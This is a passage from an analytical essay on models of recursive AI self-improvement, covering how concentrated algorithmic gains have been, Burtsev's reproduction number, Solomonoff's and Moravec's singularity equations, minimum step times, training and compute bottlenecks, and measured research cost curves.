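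Large steps also affect competition. A laboratory that finds a 7% improvement before its rivals has a small lead, while one that finds a way to double its speed works twice as fast as they do. Hanson lists factors that affect how much competitors' results vary. "Lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, increases the variation. Information leaks reduce it because rivals copy the best design.

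### How concentrated the gains have been

The history of machine learning provides some evidence about the size of steps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same performance.

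The first experiments were ablations, which changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much computation it then needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most changes reduced that computation by a factor of less than 2. All the changes tested together, including the switch from an older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7. The gains from different improvements can therefore overlap, so multiplying them can overstate the total.

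The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the LSTM, a standard network for language before 2017, with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a new rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and the remaining innovations gave 2.6-fold.

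Together these multiply to a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where two successive doublings count as twice as much as one, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and adding Chinchilla scaling brings the share to 88%.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that the gains are very uneven. It estimates a factor of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and about 1.7 each for two smaller changes, rotary embeddings and layer normalization. But for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, it estimates a factor of 7 to 11, while Gundlach and colleagues use 2. The Transformer's exact share of the total gain therefore depends on which estimates are used.

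The extrapolation is also long, since the largest models in the scaling experiments had only about 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two main innovations keep a majority share if the measured difference in how the networks scale is 25% larger or smaller. But they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and they didn't test changes in training data. Their estimate also leaves a factor of 6.5 of the original 22,000 unexplained, some of which could come from many small innovations they didn't include.

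Gains look much less concentrated when model size is fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, contributors try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on the same eight chips. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records, in which nine improvements cut the training time from 45 minutes to 7.8. Individual speedups ranged from 5% to 47%, and the largest three account for 58% of the total progress on a logarithmic scale.

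By March 2026, the time was down to 1.43 minutes, a total speedup of about 31-fold (METR, 2026). The nearly 70 improvements after the first nine averaged only about 2.5% each. According to a later METR (2026) analysis, the average speedup per contribution has stayed steady since January 2025. The AI systems that have contributed so far have made similar or slightly smaller gains, and *Aster* (2026) reports speedups of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of them.

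In its first analysis, METR also classified the records by the depth of the idea. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a training schedule, account for a factor of 21 out of 31, or about 89% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Deeper ideas didn't always produce larger speedups. Muon, a new training method, was original research that developers later used in much larger models, but it first cut the time by a factor of only 1.26. The largest of the early speedups, a factor of 1.47, came from a record that combined several smaller changes to the network. These classifications involve judgement, and the records leave out ideas that failed.

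The speedrun can't detect an insight whose benefits grow with the size of the model. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach's follow-up, finds no clear example of such an insight among the records. It estimates that training at this scale became about 1.6 times as efficient each year between 2019 and 2026, close to the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for similarly small amounts of computation.

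Scale may also help to explain why Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's efficiency gains to incremental changes. A few innovations can account for most of the gains at the largest budgets, while small ones account for most of them at a fixed modest size. A large insight can also produce a smooth curve if its benefits grow gradually with computing power, so smooth progress is weak evidence that progress consists of small insights. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, compared with LSTMs, a series of ever larger modern models would appear to gain about 63% in efficiency per year, even though their design never changes. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the gain would be a constant factor of 2.

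In the step model, the speed factor g of an insight can depend on the available computing power. An AI that improves its own software on fixed hardware would miss much of the gain from an insight like the Transformer. It might also fail to recognize such an insight, because the advantage can look modest in small experiments.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the chain-reaction idea a mathematical form that doesn't require counting insights. The model covers a whole AI research system, including its human researchers, and measures capability by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. Its reproduction number is

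R = χa / σ

The recursive gain a measures how much an increase in capability would raise later research productivity without pipeline losses or harder problems. The fraction χ is the share of that gain that remains after the development pipeline, from evaluation to training and deployment. The hardening rate σ measures how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises. Suppose a 1% increase in capability could raise research productivity by 1%, but only 0.8% remains after the pipeline, and harder problems lower productivity by 0.6%. Then R is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33.

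If these quantities are constant and nothing is lost in the pipeline, R equals the returns to research r, with a in place of λ and σ in place of β. Losses in the pipeline lower R just as parallel losses lower r.

The effect of a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1. Below this threshold, a chain reaction eventually stops without new neutrons, but AI progress doesn't stop because research continues anyway. More staff or computing power can speed up progress without changing R, since they speed up both the feedback and the hardening. Burtsev therefore warns that rapid progress doesn't show that R is above 1. A system that has just passed the threshold can also look like one that is merely improving quickly.

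The feedback takes time, because an improvement has to reach a successor system before it can speed up research. If this delay is τ_d and capability grows at a rate v, the growth rate s of a small lead satisfies

s + vσ = vσR × e^(−s × τ_d)

As research gets faster, s approaches ln R / τ_d from below. This limit has the same form as the growth rate of the nuclear pile, with R in place of k and the delay in place of the generation time. Suppose R is 1.5, the delay is six months and vσ is 1 per year. A small lead then doubles in about 2.4 years. It doubles in about a year if research becomes ten times as fast, and in 10.5 months if research becomes a hundred times as fast. Faster research can't bring the doubling time below 10.3 months unless the delay gets shorter or R rises.

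Amplification also ends if the current approach to AI has a limit. Burtsev represents this by letting σ grow without bound as capability approaches a finite frontier, so R falls toward zero as long as the gain from feedback stays finite. A new scientific idea could move the frontier outward and start another period of amplification.

Burtsev's main scenarios measure capability on a scale that starts from today's level, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the frontier at 1. The delay is six months in every scenario, and only the recursive gain a varies. The peak values of R in the table follow from the model's formulas.

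| Recursive gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

With a gain of 0.5, R stays well below 1, yet superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, R is above 1 only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the capability scale, well before AGI, but that brief period leaves the system permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

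Burtsev states repeatedly that these scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. The figure of 24 years to AGI without feedback comes from expert surveys, which Burtsev uses only to set a rough time scale. No one has directly measured a, how quickly the frontier hardens, or how much of the gain survives the pipeline.

Physical infrastructure can slow the transition without changing R. Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that capacity grows by about 28% a year. In the scenario with a gain of 3, the software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. If capacity starts at eight times what AGI requires, the hardware for superintelligence is ready by then. If it starts at only twice the requirement, the hardware isn't ready for 15.6 years.

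Several laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none of them would alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and an improvement at one produces 0.4 times as much improvement at the other. One unit of improvement then leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next cycle, so improvements grow across the pair, although they would die out in either laboratory alone. In general, improvements across all the laboratories eventually grow each cycle by a factor equal to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, which is the network's reproduction number.

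In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that share their advances freely take 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for three that share little. The open group is faster even though it puts 20% less effort into research. In a third scenario, rival blocs invest 20% more than the closed laboratories but pass on improvements slowly and unevenly. They reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, but need another 4.4 years to reach superintelligence.

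How much improvements transfer is uncertain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that company-specific advances and advances shared across the industry have contributed about equally to making small models more capable. This suggests substantial transfer between laboratories, but the paper doesn't measure how much one laboratory's improvement speeds up another's research, a quantity required for Burtsev's network model.

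## How long a step takes, and whether it can keep shrinking

The cost curve and the gain per step determine the shape of growth, and the time constant τ determines when it happens. Any forecast of that timing also depends on how much of each step gets shorter as research speeds up.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

The model in Solomonoff's 1985 essay *The time scale of artificial intelligence* is less tidy than the series later writers credit to him, in which doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. The model tracks the size of the computer science community, c, which counts both people and AI systems and starts at 1. Computing power per dollar, x, also starts at 1. Yearly spending on AI systems, R, is scaled so that R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price.

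dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

Spending adds AI researchers, and a larger community lowers the price of computing faster. The constant 0.173 is ln 2 / 4, so computing power per dollar doubles every four years with a community of size 1 and every two years with a community of size 2. People keep working throughout, whereas in the simple series AI systems do all the work.

For any R above zero, the community grows past every finite size within a fixed time, which Solomonoff puts at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equations directly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting spending by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait for this singularity less than five times as long. Solomonoff's forecast used R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand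 such machines would cost 100 million dollars forty years later. With ten million dollars of spending a year from then on, the singularity would come about 11 years later. He didn't expect infinite growth, but thought the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) examines how much weaker the feedback could be. Moravec's first version assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, which gives a singularity once computers produce the knowledge. He considered this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If speed only rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. If people also keep adding knowledge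 at a steady rate in this case, a singularity occurs after 1.57 times as long as people alone would need to add one unit of knowledge. This surprised Moravec, who had expected growth in that range to be tame.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrowed the range further. If x starts at 1 and grows at a speed equal to x^p, with p = 1.01 and a starting growth rate of 100% a year, the singularity comes after 100 years. After ten years x is about 37,600, compared with 22,000 for p = 1, and it would be hard to tell the two apart from noisy data. After 50 years x exceeds 10^30, so some physical limit would presumably have intervened by then.

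Moravec also found growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. If x grows at a speed of x × (1 + ln x), it passes 100 million within three years from the same start but stays finite on every date, because successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, which have no finite sum. If the speed is x × (1 + ln x)² instead, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ¼, 1/9, which do have a finite sum, and x reaches a singularity after one year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the first kind of growth could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, which might happen because they benefit from one another's work.

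### The 58-year estimate

*Why AI may not foom* gives the example of an AI that matches the whole research community in 2080, after 80 years of research. (In 2011, 2080 was the median date for a singularity among LessWrong users.) If the AI then adds one year's worth of research per year to those 80, it grows by 1.25% a year. The post rounds this to 1.3% and gives a doubling time of around 58 years, but the doubling time is about 55 years at 1.25% and 53 at 1.3%. The 58 may come from the rule of 72, which estimates doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate.

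The estimate correctly assumes that an AI equal to the research community makes progress only as fast as the community did. But the 58-year figure doesn't measure how hard AI research is, because if every past year added the same amount, the doubling time is always 0.69 times the number of past years. Had the AI arrived in 2030, the same reasoning would have given 21 years.

Past years probably didn't contribute equally, because the research community grew. If research effort rose by 5% a year from 2000 to 2080, all the work up to 2080 would equal only about 21 years at the final pace, and the doubling time would be about 14 years. Measured progress in language models has been much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by two thirds each year. An AI that kept up this pace would double its software's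 efficiency every 7.6 months, at least at first, though the research effort behind the past pace was growing.

The post also assumes that the AI's research capacity only equals the human community's. Human researchers would keep working too, which would cut the doubling time from 55 years to 28. Extra hardware could shorten it far more. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) predicts that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. A thousand times the community's capacity would cut the doubling time from 55 years to 20 days if parallel work lost no efficiency, and to 21 months if λ were 0.5. *Why AI may not foom* argues that careful planning could keep an AI that isn't yet superintelligent from getting extra hardware, but the AI's developers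 may want to supply it. All these corrections change τ, but growth in the post's model stays exponential.

### Steps in calendar time

The equations so far assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists. In practice, developers first have to train the improved system and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore models progress as a series of separate steps, each with a generation time T and a resulting capability A.

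The essay proves that capability has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The step times meet the Zeno condition, so T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum.
- Capability grows without bound as the steps accumulate.

If the step times have a finite sum and capability has no upper bound, infinitely many steps finish before a fixed date and carry capability past every level. Both conditions are necessary. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many steps finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many steps can't carry it past that bound.

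Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth step takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in little more than two years. This system has no singularity, because its step times have no finite sum. Now suppose the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This system has a singularity after about 101 years, but in the first fifty years A rises from 1 to only about 70. The theorem describes what happens over infinitely many steps, so it can be a poor guide to the next few decades.

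If every step takes the same amount of time, growth cannot produce a singularity, however large the gain per step. For example, if A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity after one year. If the gain arrives in yearly steps instead, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is super-exponential because the percentage rate rises every year, but A always remains finite. The same holds if steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. In Burtsev's model, a fixed delay limits the growth of a small lead for a similar reason.

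Doubling time can therefore mislead. If every step takes a year and the successive gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, the doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and six and a half weeks. An observer who tracked only doublings might extrapolate to a singularity, even though each step still takes a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that regulators could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and later reinforcement learning.

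Progress could be fast even without a singularity. According to the essay, if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

### A minimum time per step

Suppose each step requires the same amount of research and doubles research speed, the first step takes 24 months, and no step can take less than one month. The steps then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, followed by one month each. Without the one-month minimum, research speed would grow without limit as month 48 approached. With the minimum, research speed at month 48 is 64 times its starting level and keeps doubling every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year.

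At a research speed of 1,000, the system does the research for its next step in about 18 hours and waits for the rest of the month. It might use that time to find more improvements to include in the same step. If it could do this without limit, and every doubling still needed 24 months of work at the starting speed, the one-month steps would take its speed from 32 to 81, 828 and 20 trillion, and then to a number with about 250 billion digits. Even that growth is not a singularity, and the calculation is unrealistic because it assumes a system can combine any number of changes without testing them on a new version of itself. But it shows that a minimum step time limits growth only if gains per step are also limited.

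*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it very likely that a step has some minimum length. The feedback loops it describes range from decades, for developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, to seconds, for changing the software that surrounds an AI model and lets it use tools. The very short loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI model that kept rewriting its surrounding software would probably run out of useful changes if nobody improved the model itself.

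The essay then describes a plausible path with four phases. First, human researchers drive exponential progress at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, steps get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When steps reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off near a ceiling. Hardware, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data could impose this ceiling long before any limit on intelligence itself would.

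In the worked example, a ceiling of about a million times the starting speed leaves room for twenty doublings. The system reaches that ceiling after 61.5 months with the one-month minimum, compared with just under 48 months without the minimum. So the minimum removes the singularity from the model but delays reaching the ceiling by little more than a year. The third phase also depends on the cost curve, because if q exceeded g, the research part of each step would grow and eventually take longer than any fixed minimum.

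### When a tenth of each step can't be shortened

A single minimum is a crude way to represent delays, because most steps combine thinking with waiting. Suppose that in the first 24-month step, 21.6 months are work that a faster AI does faster. The other 2.4 months are training runs, experiments or chip manufacture, which take the same time however fast the AI thinks. With constant cost,

time per step = 2.4 months + 21.6 months / research speed

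where research speed now applies only to the thinking part. If each step doubles that speed, the steps take 24, 13.2, 7.8, 5.1 and 3.75 months and approach 2.4 months. No step can ever be more than ten times as short as the first. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Most of the benefit also comes early, since a research speed of 10 makes a step 5.3 times as short and a speed of 100 makes it 9.2 times as short.

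| | No minimum | Minimum of one month | 2.4 months fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second step (months) | 12 | 12 | 13.2 |
| Fifth step (months) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Tenth step (months) | 0.05 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Research speed after four years | past every finite level | 64 | 8 |
| Research speed after five years | none | 262,144 | 128 |
| Research speed after six years | none | about 1 billion | 4,096 |

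In the long run, the system with a fixed 2.4 months per step doubles its speed every 2.4 months, becoming 32 times faster each year. This growth is far slower than in the other two cases, but it would still be extraordinary.

The same arithmetic applies to the parts of an AI system. *Why AI may not foom* argues that if an AI's work is spread over many different modules, a gain of several orders of magnitude requires radical improvements to almost all of them. Cunningham and colleagues similarly conclude that if training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total falls by slightly less than half. The resulting growth spurt stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where results take little computation to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less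 with new network designs, which take a lot of computation to test.

The waiting time could change from step to step. If it grew by 10% per step because experiments became more demanding, the sixth step would be the shortest, at 4.5 months, and later ones would get longer. If it instead halved at every second step, the waiting would total 9.6 months and the thinking 43.2, so infinitely many steps would fit into 52.8 months. There would then be a singularity again, less than five months later than with no waiting.

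The wait for chips is the hardest part of a step to shorten, which is why much recent work is about whether software progress could accelerate on existing hardware. Eth and Davidson call such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion. They also examine two obstacles that would remain, the time that training takes and the limited computing power for experiments.

### Training time

Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could make training runs progressively shorter. Algorithms have already become much more efficient. In image recognition, for example, the computation needed to run a system with a given performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. When training becomes more efficient, developers can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in less time.

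Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much the second choice would slow the acceleration. It starts from a guess that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers must also halve the length of training, which took about three months when the note appeared. That takes a sixth doubling of efficiency, used entirely to shorten training. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer.

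Retraining has a larger effect on the most explosive scenarios. If one doubling of software would otherwise have doubled the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings. The argument also depends on developers being able to spread training over enough chips to finish it in half the time, and Forethought acknowledges that the delay could be much longer if they can't.

A spreadsheet model in the same note gives longer delays. It starts when a training run has just produced the first AI that can do all AI research, and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half the computing power then goes to research and half to continued training.

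| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to singularity, no retraining | After a 100-day first run | After a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The delay is longer here because the spreadsheet combines very fast research with training runs as long as today's. In the simpler argument, developers have already shortened their runs as research sped up. So retraining slows progress more if full automation comes suddenly. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if runs take 100 days at the start, but much more plausible if they take a month or less.

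Despite the note's title, the spreadsheet models one system that keeps training, rather than retraining from scratch. All the system's earlier training continues to count, which probably makes the delays too short. The note mentions that the researcher Ege Erdil built a version with retraining from scratch but gives no results from it. The spreadsheet also leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as running an existing model more efficiently, and this has the opposite effect on the delays. Its dates also depend on the assumption that training can speed up without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that training time will stop falling at some point, which would end the approach to a singularity early.

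### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Automated researchers also have to test their ideas, and fixed hardware limits how many tests they can run. How much this limit matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, a cost-minimising firm will use σ% more computing per employee.

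Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research computing power K and researchers L into a single quantity of research effort:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects the importance of computing power. The formula doesn't apply at σ = 1, where F is K^γ × L^(1−γ). In the table, K is 1, γ is 0.5, and only the number of researchers increases.

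| Researchers | F if σ = 0.5 | F if σ = 1 | F if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers can at most double research effort, whereas if σ is 2, effort keeps rising almost in proportion to their number.

The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, as in Jones's equation. If σ equals 1, it becomes (1−γ) × λ > β. With λ = 1, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, growth would accelerate if σ were above 1 and slow down if σ equaled 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion.

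One estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to wages, these firms used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers could replace computing power quite easily.

But the largest models also grew over those years, so an experiment close to their size needed more computation. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research computing power divided by the computing power used to train the firm's leading models. In this version, experiments became more expensive relative to employees, yet the share of spending on wages still fell. That suggests the firms couldn't easily replace experiments with employees. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable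 from zero, the lowest value possible in the theory. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was one third of training computing power at every firm in every year, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, which would make research computing nine times training computing instead of one third of it. Both estimates of σ would be the same with any constant ratio, but they would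 change if the ratio shifted over the years. The first estimate is also doubtful because σ fell to around zero when Whitfill and Wu added the size of the training runs to the calculation, when it should have stayed about the same.

Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. This is right if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain informative, but not if researchers have to experiment near the frontier and the leading models keep using as much computing power as before. In that case, the efficiency gain makes both the experimental models and the leading models more capable, without increasing the number of near-frontier experiments. A laboratory could run more of these experiments by using less computing power to train its leading models, but it would give up some capability.

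Better extrapolation from small experiments is another way round the limit. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a leading model gives the same information as a full-size one, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant factor like this doesn't affect the condition for an explosion, but AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating could change the outcome. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older networks was much smaller at easy performance targets than at hard ones, which suggests that such improvement would be difficult. Researchers can also choose experiments more carefully, like the AI in Hertling's example that discards hopeless ideas without testing them.

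Automated researchers also use computing power, some of which could otherwise go to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They don't know how large the share had become, so it may still be small.

Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a different bottleneck, the research tasks that only people can do. In the model, a 1% rise in the level of technology reduces the share of such tasks by μ%. If μ is 0.5, doubling the technology level cuts the share from 10% to about 7%. If tasks were done one after another, as in the example with 2.4 fixed months, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to fourteenfold. But the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and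 experiments, so it can't show whether such shortages would prevent an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution between labour and computing power inconclusive. They propose a direct test in which a company would randomly vary how much labour and experimental computing power its research teams get. Because this would be expensive, they suggest that AI labour could replace human labour in the test. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

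## What has been measured about the cost of successive improvements

Most measurements of the cost curve compare a technology's growth rate with that of the research effort behind it. If a technology doubles at regular intervals while research effort grows by 15% per interval, each doubling takes about 15% more work than the last. In this section, the cost factor per doubling, q, is the factor by which research effort must grow from one doubling to the next to keep the pace steady, including any parallel losses. It equals 2^(1/r), where r is the returns to research.

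### Computer chips

The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that maintaining this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

That rise is spread over more than twenty doublings, so the increase per doubling is small. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on the working paper, research productivity in semiconductors falls by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, each two-year doubling takes about 15% more research effort than the one before. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to the same paper, reports 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which would put the increase at 12%. With either figure, q is far below the threshold of 2, and r is between 5 and 6.

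If research speed in the chip industry had risen in proportion to chip density, this cost curve would have produced an explosion. With q = 1.15 and a first doubling of two years, infinitely many doublings would have fit into 4.7 years. But each doubling still took about two years, because faster chips didn't replace the people who designed them. Each generation also needed new factories and machines, which took capital and years to build.

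Better computers made chip designers somewhat more productive, so the 15% increase in staff per doubling understates how much the work required grew. If each doubling made designers 10% more productive, the work required grew by about 27% per doubling, though the industry needed only 15% more staff to do it. An AI that did all the research itself would have to do the full 27% more work for each successive doubling.

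*Must-Read* objects to saying that chip research has become "harder". By its count, chips have become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added far more density than the first but took only 18 times as many researchers. The number of researchers needed per unit of added density has therefore fallen by a factor of almost two million. The arithmetic is right, but it measures fixed gains in density rather than proportional ones, and the threshold of 2 applies to doublings.

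Chips are also an unusually favourable case. Bloom and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.32 for the productivity of the whole American economy, so each doubling would take 8.6 times as much research as the last.

### Chess engines and other software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the economy-wide data and reached a similar estimate of r, about 0.25. But it found that productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 yearly observations contain only about as much information as three for separating parallel losses from harder ideas. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They also cite critics who think the result for chips changes under other reasonable measures of research effort, so the 15% is less certain than the 18-fold figure makes it seem.

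Their best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its Elo gains between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency gains, meaning reductions in the computing needed for the same playing strength. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, where developers try out changes to the engine. The data gave 255 usable observations and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

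For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They combined this rate with the number of authors publishing on the subject and deliberately vague starting assumptions about r.

| Field | Period | r (90% range) | Cost factor per doubling (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 2013–2024 | 0.83 (about 0.6–1.1) | 2.3 (1.9–3.3) |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.6 (1.3–2.3) |
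| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.5 (1.2–4.5) |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 1.2 (1.1–1.7) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.9 (1.3–17) |

Only the range for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, lies entirely on the explosive side of the threshold. That result is weakly supported, because the assumed doubling time of two years comes from combining the doubling time of Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

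The choice of research measure can matter more than the statistics. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months while the number of authors grew by roughly 90% a year, so the simple ratio of their growth rates is 1.45. Erdil and colleagues counted only authors who worked on deep learning for vision. If the relevant group were broader and grew by 30% a year, the ratio would be 3.5. This choice matters especially in young fields, where a narrow group that starts small can grow very fast.

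The simple ratio can also be misleading even when the data are good. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the full estimate. The ratio is reliable only if both rates have been steady for long enough, but Stockfish's progress jumped sharply in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

Other problems affect all these estimates. Experiments have used more and more computing power, so a study that counts only researchers overestimates r by attributing the resulting progress to them. Researchers may also join a field because it is progressing quickly, so progress may be partly causing effort. And the improved software didn't do the research in any of these fields. A more efficient chess engine reduces the computing power needed for testing, but it doesn't generate the next change to its own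 code.

Modellers use the estimates anyway, for lack of better ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default r of 1.25 for software, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32. This gives a cost factor of about 1.7 per doubling. If AI did all the research with those values, each doubling would take only about 5% less time than the last, and the pace of progress would double after 12.5 doublings. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r is still 1.25, but the pace would double after five doublings, the same number that Forethought's note on retraining starts from. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the sizes of λ and β.

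The estimates agree more on whether successive improvements get more or less costly. Cunningham and colleagues cite both Erdil's team and Eth and Davidson for the finding that accumulating ideas would not by itself make software progress accelerate. Without AI help with the research, later improvements cost more than earlier ones.

### The 15% threshold for language models

Language models now do some AI research, so the gain in research speed from improving them matters as well as the cost. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly compared the two. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. One ECI point can serve as a step.

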